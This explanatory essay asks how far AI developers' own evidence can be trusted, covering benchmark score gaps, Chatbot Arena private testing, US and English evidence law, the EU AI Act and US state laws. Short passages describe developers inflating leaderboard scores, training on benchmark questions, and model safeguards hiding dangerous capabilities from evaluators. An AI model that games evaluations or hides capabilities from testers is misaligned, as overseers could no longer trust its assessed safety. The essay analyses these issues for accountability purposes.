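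A broader comparison found an even smaller gap. *How We Built This*, the methodology page of a project that matched developers' scores with independent ones as of March 2026, reports that developers' scores were about 0.2 points higher on average. The exact figure is doubtful because the project's own audit found 27 problems with its method. The project also had enough matched scores for only 15 benchmarks, because most benchmarks have results from just one source.

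The most likely reason for this honesty is that cheating would be easy to catch, because anyone can pay for access to one of these models and ask it the same questions. The Gujarat auditors did not have to worry about being caught so easily.

Close agreement between a developer's published score and an independent one doesn't prove that the model is as good as its score. If the developer had trained the model on the benchmark's questions, both scores would be too high by the same amount. *How We Built This* lists this among the things its method can't detect.

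### Same model, different settings

Scores are harder to reproduce when they depend on choices made by whoever runs the test. The developers of *dQwen3.5* (2026), a family of language models, reran tests that rival developers had reported for their own models. Over 18 comparisons the typical difference was about 2 points, but two coding scores differed by about 13. Dream-7B, for example, scored 44.5 in the rerun on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, against a published 57.9. The original developers had used different settings for generating the code or tidying it before marking. The dQwen3.5 team used one fixed setting for every model, which is fair in one sense, but the team also stood to gain if its rivals scored low.

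Settings matter more when the model has to work through a long task using software tools. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reports a 17.3-point gap between a developer's score for a Claude model and the score from a standardised set-up. It also found that the same model's score varied by 5.2 points depending on which software connected it to its tools. Both figures come from its blog, so they are weaker evidence than the other comparisons here.

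A well-known gap between a developer's score and an outsider's involved OpenAI's o3 model and FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. When OpenAI unveiled o3 in December 2024, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the model could solve over 25% of them. According to BusinessGhana, he said every model then available scored below 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Dataconomy (2025) reported that it scored about 10% on Epoch AI's own test.

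Several things could explain the difference. Chen had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model could use a lot of computing power on each problem. The public version of o3 was also a different model, tuned for chat and product use. GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) quotes Epoch AI's explanation, which adds that OpenAI may have used better supporting software and that Epoch AI had tested o3 on a newer release of the problems. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. So OpenAI hadn't published a false score, but the one it announced on stage came from a system that its customers couldn't buy.

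Epoch AI wasn't a fully independent tester here. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and commissioned 300 of its problems. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had seen many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, and that only a verbal agreement stopped it from training on them. Epoch AI kept a separate set private. The funding would be a good reason to doubt a flattering result, but Epoch AI's result was far below OpenAI's headline figure.

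### Private tests on a public leaderboard

An outside body runs Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes, but developers could choose which of their private test scores became public. Singh and colleagues tested how much that choice could help a developer by submitting two identical copies of one model, without telling the organisers they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

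LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed these findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly attributes the gap between the identical copies to noise, since each score has a margin of error of about 20 points. But a developer can still benefit from that noise by publishing the higher of two scores.

LMArena has a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but elsewhere the same paper gives about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena objects that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes come in after release. An 11-point gain could still move a model up a place or two, since four models were within 17 points of each other.

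New votes correct a lucky score only if people are voting on the same model the public can use. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report, notes that Meta may have entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users could get. Meta's own GPQA Diamond score for Maverick was within 3 points of Epoch AI's. Under the policy LMArena updated in September 2025, the leaderboard lists only generally available models.

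### Claims that nobody outside can rerun

To repeat a test, an outsider needs the same model, questions and settings. Scores reproduce best when the questions are public and have one right answer each, and when anyone can use the model.

Developers and testers often publish results without the settings they used. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found that 98% of 5,079 published results on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, lacked the details an outsider would need to verify them. Two outside testers reported scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2, which comes in several sizes, so the testers may have used different models. Neither tester had made the model, so independence alone didn't make their results comparable.

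Developers may not ask outsiders to test their models, even when outsiders could. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only 8 included any evaluation by a third party. In 22 of them, the developers had copied at least some of their rivals' scores from other reports, so a lead over a rival could come from a difference in testing.

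Outsiders can't check other claims because the model or the questions are private. Nobody outside OpenAI could have repeated the December test of o3 at the time, and nobody can now repeat a test on a version that its developer has withdrawn. Developers also have good reasons to keep some safety tests secret. A test of whether a model helps people make chemical weapons could help someone make them, and a model could learn the answers if the questions were public.

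Some claims are about a company's conduct rather than test results, such as "our staff review every incident" or "no customer data left our systems". An outsider can check these only by looking at the company's records or talking to its staff.

The close agreement on GPQA Diamond is therefore weak evidence that private safety tests or claims about conduct are accurate. Developers know that anyone can check their published benchmark scores, but when they report a private test, they are closer to the position of the Gujarat auditors before the re-checks began. The triage company's miss rate can be partly checked, because a hospital can run the software on its own old records, but it can't repeat the company's test unless the company hands over the 1,000 cases and the cutoff it used.

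## How do courts treat a company's own evidence of safety?

A hospital can only ask for the 1,000 cases and the cutoff behind the triage company's miss rate, but a US federal court can order the company to hand them over. Before a civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other in a stage called discovery, although legal privilege protects some of them. If a patient dies after the software ranked her low and her family sues, the family may see more of the company's testing than any customer has.

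The company's 2024 test report, which records 4 misses in 1,000 urgent cases, helps its defence, so the company wants the judge to admit the report and the jury to give it weight. US courts often admit company test records, partly because the exclusion rules have wide exceptions and partly because judges mostly apply those rules only when the other side objects.

### The same report from either side

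The 2024 report is hearsay if the company offers it to prove that its software misses 4 urgent cases in 1,000, because the engineer wrote it outside the trial (*Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article; Exclusions from Hearsay*). Federal courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies.

The official committee note in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) lists perception, memory and narration as factors in evaluating a witness. The engineer who ran the test could have miscounted the misses, forgotten that she dropped 40 cases with incomplete records, or used "miss" in a sense that no nurse would. If she testifies, she has to answer questions about all of this under oath, whereas the family's lawyer can't question a document.

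The company can avoid the problem by calling the engineer to testify. Her account of what she did and saw is ordinary testimony, and her salary affects only how much weight it gets. But she may have left the company, and she is unlikely to remember 1,000 cases two years later.

The company can also offer the report as evidence of what its managers believed, which matters if the family claims they sold the software recklessly. Used that way, the report isn't hearsay, because it is relevant whether or not the figure in it is right. The judge can tell the jurors to consider it only on that point.

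The family faces none of these obstacles. Under Rule 801, a statement isn't hearsay if a party offers it against the opponent who made, adopted or authorised it, or whose employee made it on a matter within the scope of the job. According to Indiana University's notes on the rule, a party can't use this provision to offer its own statements. The family therefore only has to show that the report is the company's, but the company needs an exception to get it admitted.

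| Evidence | Company offers it to prove the software is safe | Family offers it against the company |
|---|---|---|
| Web page claiming a miss rate under 1 in 100 | Hearsay, and no obvious exception | Not hearsay |
| 2024 test report | Hearsay, but may qualify as a business record | Not hearsay |
| Engineer's message that the software does badly at rural hospitals | Company would hardly offer it | Not hearsay if it concerned her work and she still worked there |
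| Engineer's testimony in court | Not hearsay | Not hearsay |

Many older courts would not admit an employee's statement against a company unless the company had authorised the employee to speak for it. *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions*, part of a treatise on evidence, gives the example of a truck driver who hits a car and says he shouldn't have been drinking. Those courts would have excluded his words. The federal rule allows them, so a junior engineer's message can also count as the company's own statement.

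The hearsay rule treats the two sides differently because it protects a party from statements that party can't test. The company doesn't need protection from its own words, because it can call its own staff to explain them. A statement can therefore be used against the company even if it wasn't damaging when the company made it, so the family could offer the cheerful web page to prove what the company promised.

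The rule fits likelihood-ratio reasoning fairly well, since a company's admission of failure is much stronger evidence than its announcement of success. But it also gives companies a reason to discourage frank messages, which they know opponents can use, or to avoid tests that might go badly.

### Company records as evidence for the company

The company's best chance of getting the report admitted is the business records exception, Rule 803(6). *§ 33.10 Business Records*, from the same treatise, sets out the requirements the 2024 report would have to meet.

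- It must record an act, event, condition, opinion or diagnosis. A test and its result qualify.
- Somebody must have made it at or near the time, from firsthand knowledge or from information supplied by a person who had it. A report that the engineer wrote within a week of the test should pass.
- The company must have kept it in the course of a regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. Quarterly tests satisfy this more easily than a single test for a sales brochure.
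- The person in charge of the records, or another qualified witness, must confirm these facts in court or in a written certificate.
- Neither the source of the information nor the way the company prepared the record may suggest that it is untrustworthy.

The report also contains other people's statements. Doctors at three hospitals decided which of the 1,000 patients had been urgent, and those labels are hearsay within hearsay. Each layer needs its own exception to the hearsay rule, though the hospitals' files will often qualify as business records too.

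The trustworthiness condition favours the company, which doesn't have to prove that its business record is trustworthy. The record meets this condition if "the opponent does not show" a lack of trustworthiness, according to *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a copy of the rules on the study site Crushendo. This is an exception to the usual burden. The committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules wants to add a general sentence to Rule 104, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). It would require the party offering evidence to establish the preliminary facts on the balance of probabilities "unless otherwise provided", and the rules already provide otherwise for a business record's trustworthiness.

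Regular record-keeping can also hurt the company. If it reviews its misses every week but has no records of those reviews for March, the family can use the gap as evidence that no review took place, under the hearsay exception for the absence of a business record.

In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's refusal to admit a railroad's record of an accident. A train had hit a car at a crossing in Massachusetts, and two days later the train's engineer gave a signed statement to a railroad official. The engineer died before the trial, and the railroad offered the statement as a record made in the regular course of its business. The railroad may well have taken such statements after every accident, but the Court found that their main use was "in litigating, not in railroading". If routine alone were enough, a company could get its side of the story admitted as a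 business record simply by making a habit of writing it down.

The appeals court in the same case put more stress on motive, describing such a report as "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". Harvard Wiki's *Accident Reports*, a set of teaching materials, treats trustworthiness rather than routine as the test under the modern rule. In its classroom problem, two drivers collide on the job, and within three hours each writes a report that clears the writer and blames the other for running a red light.

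But *Palmer* doesn't bar every accident report. In *Lewis v. Baker* (1975), a federal appeals court in New York let a railroad use its own accident and inspection reports against an injured brakeman. The employees who wrote the reports had not been involved in the accident, so they had no need to clear themselves, and the railroad also used such reports for purposes other than lawsuits.

The triage company's quarterly report looks more like the reports in *Lewis*. The engineer had a general interest in good results, but no patient had died yet and she wasn't defending herself. A judge would probably admit the report and let the jury weigh that interest. A test that the company ran for its lawyers after the death would look more like the statement in *Palmer*.

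### Evidence from the company's expert

A company will usually want someone to explain its test to the jury and draw conclusions from it. That requires an expert witness, who can be an employee. Under the current Rule 702 in U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the party calling the expert must show the judge that four conditions are more likely than not met: the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

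Suppose the engineer wants to testify that the software was safe enough to sell to the rural hospital where the patient died. Her 1,000 cases came from three city hospitals. Rural patients may arrive later or have sparser records, so the miss rate could be quite different for them. The judge has to decide both whether she counted correctly and whether her method reliably supports a conclusion about this hospital.

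Before a 2023 amendment, many judges would have left that question to the jury. Furman explains that courts and litigants had been treating the rule's requirements as matters of weight, which was one reason for writing the standard of proof into the text. An expert who fails the requirements should now never testify before the jury. The judge still doesn't decide whether the software is safe, and an expert whose method passes can be wrong.

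If the judge lets the engineer testify, the family can cross-examine her about her pay, the cutoff and the number of tests she ran. If the company published only the best of twenty tests, discovery and cross-examination can reveal the other nineteen, and the jury can then discount the published result by roughly the right amount.

An inadmissible report can still influence the verdict through an expert's testimony. Under Rule 703, experts may base their opinions on inadmissible material if experts in their field would reasonably rely on that kind of material. They may show it to the jury only if its value in helping jurors evaluate the opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. The triage company's expert might therefore be allowed to say that her opinion takes account of company testing, but not to show jurors the figure of 4 in 1,000.

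### Research done for a lawsuit

In 1993 the Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, which made federal judges responsible for checking that scientific testimony is reliable. The Court suggested that judges ask whether the method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is and whether it is generally accepted. The case then went back to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which in 1995 added the question of why the expert did the research.

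Parents of children with limb defects sued over Bendectin, a drug the mothers had taken for morning sickness. The published studies hadn't found that it caused birth defects, but the parents' experts offered new analyses and concluded that it did. The court thought it very significant whether experts were testifying about research they had done independently of the litigation or had developed their opinions in order to testify. Being paid didn't disqualify an expert, but the judges observed that "a scientist's normal workplace is the lab or the field, not the courtroom", and that findings on record before an expert is hired limit how far the expert can tailor testimony later.

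An expert who did research for the lawsuit could still qualify in other ways, such as through peer review and publication. Otherwise, the expert had to explain exactly how they had reached their conclusions and point to an objective source showing that their method was sound. None of the parents' experts had published their work on Bendectin, and the court excluded their testimony and ruled for the drug company.

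If anything, this ruling helps companies, because a company usually tests its product before anyone sues, while a family usually hires its experts afterwards. The triage company can point out that the 2024 report existed before the patient fell ill. The engineer was not preparing to testify in 2024, but her employer did have a product to sell. The ruling protects a court against bias from litigation but does little about commercial bias, which the family has to expose in cross-examination.

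A Texas case illustrates the kind of expert report that judges worry about. 3M hired an engineer as an expert witness after a deadly explosion at a Houston factory in 2020. *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026), by the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck, reports that he produced about 350 pages of his ChatGPT history during his deposition, the sworn questioning before trial, although the court hadn't compelled him to. One of his requests was "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The injured parties' lawyers then called him to testify at trial. The jury awarded $61.5 million and put 30% of the fault on 3M. The article doesn't establish how much the chat history affected the verdict, but a jury that heard of such a request could reasonably conclude that the report would have cleared 3M whatever the facts were.

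The Supreme Court went further in a footnote to *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), in which Exxon sought to reduce the punitive damages for the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. Experiments with mock juries had found that punitive awards were unpredictable, which helped Exxon's argument. The Court noted this research but, because Exxon had paid for part of it, wrote "we decline to rely on it".

No evidence rule required the Court to give the research no weight. The judges were reading published studies on a question of law, with no jury to protect. Their choice seems too strict as a general policy, because a sponsored study can still be informative. It has some merit, though. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored drug trials did no worse on the standard checks for bias, so a judge who examined the studies carefully might not have detected it. The Court also didn't need the studies, since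 it had other evidence on punitive awards and limited the award to about $500 million anyway. In trials, judges often admit company-funded research and leave the jury to weigh the funding.

### When software supplies the opinion

A party may also offer the software's output as evidence. Suppose the hospital uses the low ranking to argue that the patient showed no sign of urgency when she arrived. Its only witness is the nurse who entered her details. The ranking is equivalent to an expert's opinion, but nobody in court can explain how the software reached it.

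Rule 702 applies if an expert relies on the software, but it doesn't clearly apply if the output is introduced by itself or through a witness like the nurse. Furman writes that the hearsay rule probably doesn't help either, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Bellin still thinks the existing rules are mostly adequate, and he proposes a "hearsay solution" in the title of his article.

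The committee's own solution was a new Rule 707. Under the version it published in August 2025, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have had to meet the same standards as expert testimony. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8 to 1 to publish it, with the Department of Justice against. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, objected that the rule could also cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Other critics feared that poorer litigants couldn't afford the technical experts. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

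In May 2026 the committee revised the rule instead of moving it forward. Under the new draft, a party offering AI output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. A judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances, and the draft note mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

The draft note also suggests that judges consider whether "entities independent of the developer" have evaluated the system, and whether those evaluators and the opposing party can access it, for example through research licences. The triage company's own test would still count, but a judge would have a reason to ask who else had tested the software. Independent testing would be one consideration among several, so evidence from a system without it could still be admitted. To help jurors weigh the evidence that is admitted, the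 note recommends that judges consider warning them that a machine's output can be wrong.

None of this is law. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that expert panelists at a committee meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026 struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By early November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Until a rule takes effect, judges will have to apply the older rules to output like the ranking.

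### England: admit it, then weigh it

For English civil courts, the main question about the triage company's report is how much weight to give it. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, a court can't exclude evidence just because it is hearsay, and a document from a business's records needs little more than a certificate signed by an officer of the business to be admitted. A judge without a jury decides nearly all civil cases, so the judge who admits the report also decides how much it proves.

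Section 4 of the Act directs the judge to consider any circumstances that bear on the reliability of hearsay, and lists six in particular. The table applies those six to the 2024 report and to a new one that the company writes after the family sues.

| What the judge may consider | 2024 report | Report written after the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the party could reasonably have called the person who made the statement | Counts against the company if the engineer still works there | The same |
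| Whether the person made it at the time of the events | Yes, if she wrote it up straight after the test | Yes for the new test, but not for how the software ran in 2024 |
| Whether it is hearsay at more than one remove | Yes, because it repeats the doctors' labels | Probably the same |
| Whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent | The company wanted to sell the software | The company also wants to win the case |
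| Whether it was an edited account, a joint effort or written for a particular purpose | Depends on who revised it | Written for the defence, perhaps with lawyers |
| Whether the circumstances suggest an attempt to prevent proper evaluation of its weight | Only if the company withholds the cases and the cutoff | The same |

The Act doesn't say how much weight each factor carries, and a judge can believe a report that does badly on several of them. The family can also ask the court for permission to call the engineer and cross-examine her on the report. If the company refuses to explain why it didn't call her, the judge may well count that against it.

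Expert witnesses in England have a duty to help the court, and under the Civil Procedure Rules this duty overrides any obligation to whoever instructs or pays them. Each expert must confirm in the report that they understand it. A company's employee can still be eligible. In *Field v Leeds City Council*, the Court of Appeal accepted that a council could in principle use its own surveyor, provided he was qualified and understood his duty to the court. The expert's employment then affects the weight of his evidence, since a promise to be impartial doesn't remove unconscious bias and he will still work for the same employer after the trial.

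The Horizon Issues judgment of December 2019, part of *Bates v Post Office*, is the most relevant English example for software. Horizon was the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied for Post Office branches. When Horizon showed money missing from branches, the Post Office held the people running them responsible and prosecuted many of them. The Post Office insisted for years that Horizon was robust. About 550 claimants argued that faults in the software could have caused the shortfalls.

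The judge, Peter Fraser, admitted the Post Office's evidence, including testimony from Fujitsu employees and an expert on computer systems, but largely rejected it. He found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was not remotely robust, that its successor also had many bugs in its early years, and that there was a material risk that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat".

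Fujitsu's internal records did much to undermine the Post Office's assurances that Horizon was reliable. Its support staff had kept a log of known errors and separate records of individual faults. The Post Office at first resisted handing over the error log. Like the assurances, the log came from the side that wanted Horizon to look reliable, but engineers had written it to help them fix faults, before anyone needed it for this case. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, also testified that staff could change branch data remotely. The Post Office had publicly denied this, but the judge found that it was true.

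The Post Office also relied on what Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, had told other witnesses, without calling him to testify. The first factor in section 4 covers this situation, since the claimants could not question the person who knew the most.

Courts had earlier convicted branch operators based partly on Horizon's figures. English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, and defendants without access to Fujitsu's logs had little chance of finding such evidence. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the convictions. In those cases the presumption gave the supplier's unsupported assurance far more weight than it deserved.

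### Europe: a penalty for withholding the test

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it riskier for a company to keep such records to itself. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive leaves the question of which evidence a court may consider largely to national law. In countries such as Germany, civil judges are mostly free to weigh whatever evidence the parties present.

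Under the directive, an injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But companies hold most of the evidence on how their software works. If the patient had died in a hospital in Lyon, her family could present enough facts to make their claim plausible, such as her symptoms on arrival and the low ranking. The court could then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, including the test report, the 1,000 cases and the cutoff. The order has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

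If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the software was defective. It must also do so if the family shows that the software didn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the family shows that the defect or link is likely but faces excessive difficulty proving it despite disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The directive's preamble gives machine learning and the need to explain an AI system's inner workings as examples of such complexity. A family might therefore succeed without working out why the software ranked the patient low.

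The company can rebut all of these presumptions, and its own test report is admissible as rebuttal evidence if national law allows it. A company with good records therefore has a reason to produce them promptly. Hiding a bad result now helps a company much less, because refusing to disclose it leads to a presumption that may be as damaging as the result.

The penalty works less well against a company that never ran a test, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence the company has. Other presumptions could still apply, for example if EU medical-device law required the company to evaluate the software and it hadn't. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a hospital that sued the triage company for its own losses would have to rely on its contract and on ordinary national rules of evidence.

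## When do regulators accept self-assessment?

A regulator can demand evidence before any hospital installs the triage company's software, whereas in a lawsuit outsiders might not see the company's test report until a patient has died. For most AI systems, though, regulators in the EU and the United States let the company produce the evidence itself. They do so because outside assessors are scarce and expensive, and because they expect their power to inspect records and impose fines later to keep companies honest.

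### The EU's two routes

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they are used in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, education, hiring and credit scoring. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually the maker) must establish that it meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, a step called a conformity assessment.

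Article 43 of the EU AI Act lets providers assess their own high-risk systems in seven of the eight areas listed in Annex III. Only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need assessment by an outside organization, called a notified body, and providers can avoid this by fully applying official technical standards.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider |
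| Biometric system, official standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| Medical device or other regulated product that contains high-risk AI | Whoever the law on that product requires |

The Act's name for self-assessment is internal control. The provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. No outsider has to read the documentation first, but the provider must keep it and give it to authorities on request.

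A provider that needs a notified body can choose any of them and pays for the work, just as the Gujarat plants chose and paid their own auditors. Notified bodies work under stricter independence rules, but a provider can still look for a lenient one. The exception is systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, for which a public authority acts as the notified body.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 law that amends the EU's AI Act, changed this arrangement for some systems. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, and the system needs an outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is generally responsible for it. The Commission then picks the notified body, and the company pays. That removes the assessor's reason to please the company in the hope of being chosen again.

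The triage company's software falls into two categories. Annex III covers systems that sort emergency patients, and that category alone would allow internal control. But software that informs treatment decisions is usually also a medical device, and EU medical-device law generally requires a notified body to assess it. Under the Omnibus, a system in both categories follows the product law, so the triage company needs an outside assessor. The Omnibus also clarifies that a manufacturer doesn't need one merely because its product contains high-risk AI.

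Providers can also decide that a system on the Annex III list isn't high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. They must document that decision and register the system in an EU database. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission wanted to drop the registration duty, but the Parliament and the Council kept it in simplified form. Registration lets authorities see which companies have exempted their own systems and check those decisions against what the products do.

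The Commission can require assessment by notified bodies for more of the AI systems listed in Annex III without a new law. It must first consider how well internal control is working and whether there are enough notified bodies to take on the work.

### What following a standard proves

Companies that assess themselves also benefit from harmonised standards, technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under *Article 40*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the law presumes that a system conforming to such a standard meets the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities.

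Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and a harmonised standard sets out how to measure whether the software ranks women lower than equally qualified men. The company runs the test, finds that the software passes and signs the declaration. An authority that suspects the result is wrong has to show why.

The presumption has an advantage, because a good standard fixes the method and perhaps the pass mark before the test, which makes a pass more informative. But the company itself reports that it followed the standard, and the law gives that report more weight than the evidence alone would justify. English criminal courts made a similar presumption about Horizon's reliability. An EU authority is better placed than the branch operators were, because it can demand the provider's documentation, but it has to suspect a problem first.

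Cooley names the delay in the standards as the main reason the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, only days before most were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Providers of older systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. Until those dates, a company that says its high-risk system "complies with the AI Act" is describing its preparations, because the high-risk duties don't bind it yet.

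Notified bodies face a tight schedule too. Those already approved under product laws can assess AI in those products if authorities have checked their competence, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that the approval process might not start until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to approve the bodies and assess the devices. Team-NB's members are paid for this work and would benefit from easier approval, but the dates support their complaint.

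### When the Commission does the testing

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of the largest models, which carry "systemic risk" under the Act, have extra duties, including testing the models and reducing that risk.

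Providers do this testing themselves, but the Commission can test a model too. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the information it has requested from the provider isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these information requests as the foundation of enforcement, since providers face fines for incomplete or misleading answers. A Commission evaluation is therefore a fallback, and most models may never go through one.

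*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the European Commission unusually strong powers in these evaluations. The Commission can demand the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its source code and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the testers do, so the provider can't learn the tests and prepare for them.

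The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with the provider, and whether they have had contracts with that provider or any other over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but does not help choose one. The rule mostly covers past contracts rather than the prospect of future ones, though the experts must stay independent during the appointment and declare their interests.

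These evaluations may be useful mainly as a deterrent. A provider that reports a private test to the AI Office now has to consider that someone may repeat it with full access, much as the Gujarat auditors had to consider the re-checks. The deterrent depends on the Commission using its power often enough for providers to take it seriously.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Providers of the largest models can show that they meet their duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which requires independent external evaluators to assess a model for systemic risk, in addition to the provider's own tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security rules. The provider must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal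 calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety restrictions.

That last item matters because a model's refusals of dangerous requests can hide what it is able to do. An evaluator who tests only the public version may report that the model gave no help with a weapon, when its safeguards blocked that help during the test. The finding doesn't show what the model could do if someone later got round those safeguards.

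The copy of the Code on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines an independent external evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the provider's control, and contracts should protect that freedom. A developer can presumably pay an evaluator without making it dependent, but independence is hard to judge when a small testing firm gets half its income from one developer.

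A provider doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The provider first decides whether either exception applies, though the AI Office can challenge its decision. The Code requires providers to publish summaries of their safety reports only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and lets them remove sensitive commercial information. Companies can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, and show compliance in another way.

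### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on publication. It applies to developers of very large models, with most duties falling on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to use any. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement.

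SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. A false claim on a company's website can therefore lead to financial penalties.

But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. If a false statement had a 10% chance of discovery, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. The law protects whistleblowers, which should raise that chance. But it exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it does little about a developer that tested its model badly and believed the result. It also doesn't stop a developer from writing an undemanding framework and truthfully reporting that it followed it.

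Two other California measures concern the assessors. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models and given developers with a certificate a defence in some lawsuits. That defence would give developers a reason to seek the organisation most willing to certify them. AB 1405, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed it, took up that problem by requiring AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and letting members of the public report their misconduct.

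New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

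Illinois' SB 315 goes further and provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Their value will depend partly on who picks the auditor and whether anyone re-checks the work, both of which mattered in Gujarat.

| | What developers must produce | Must an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published framework and a report for each new model | No, but they must say whether one did |
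| New York, RAISE Act | Published framework and incident reports | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Safety framework and model reports | Yes, with two exceptions |

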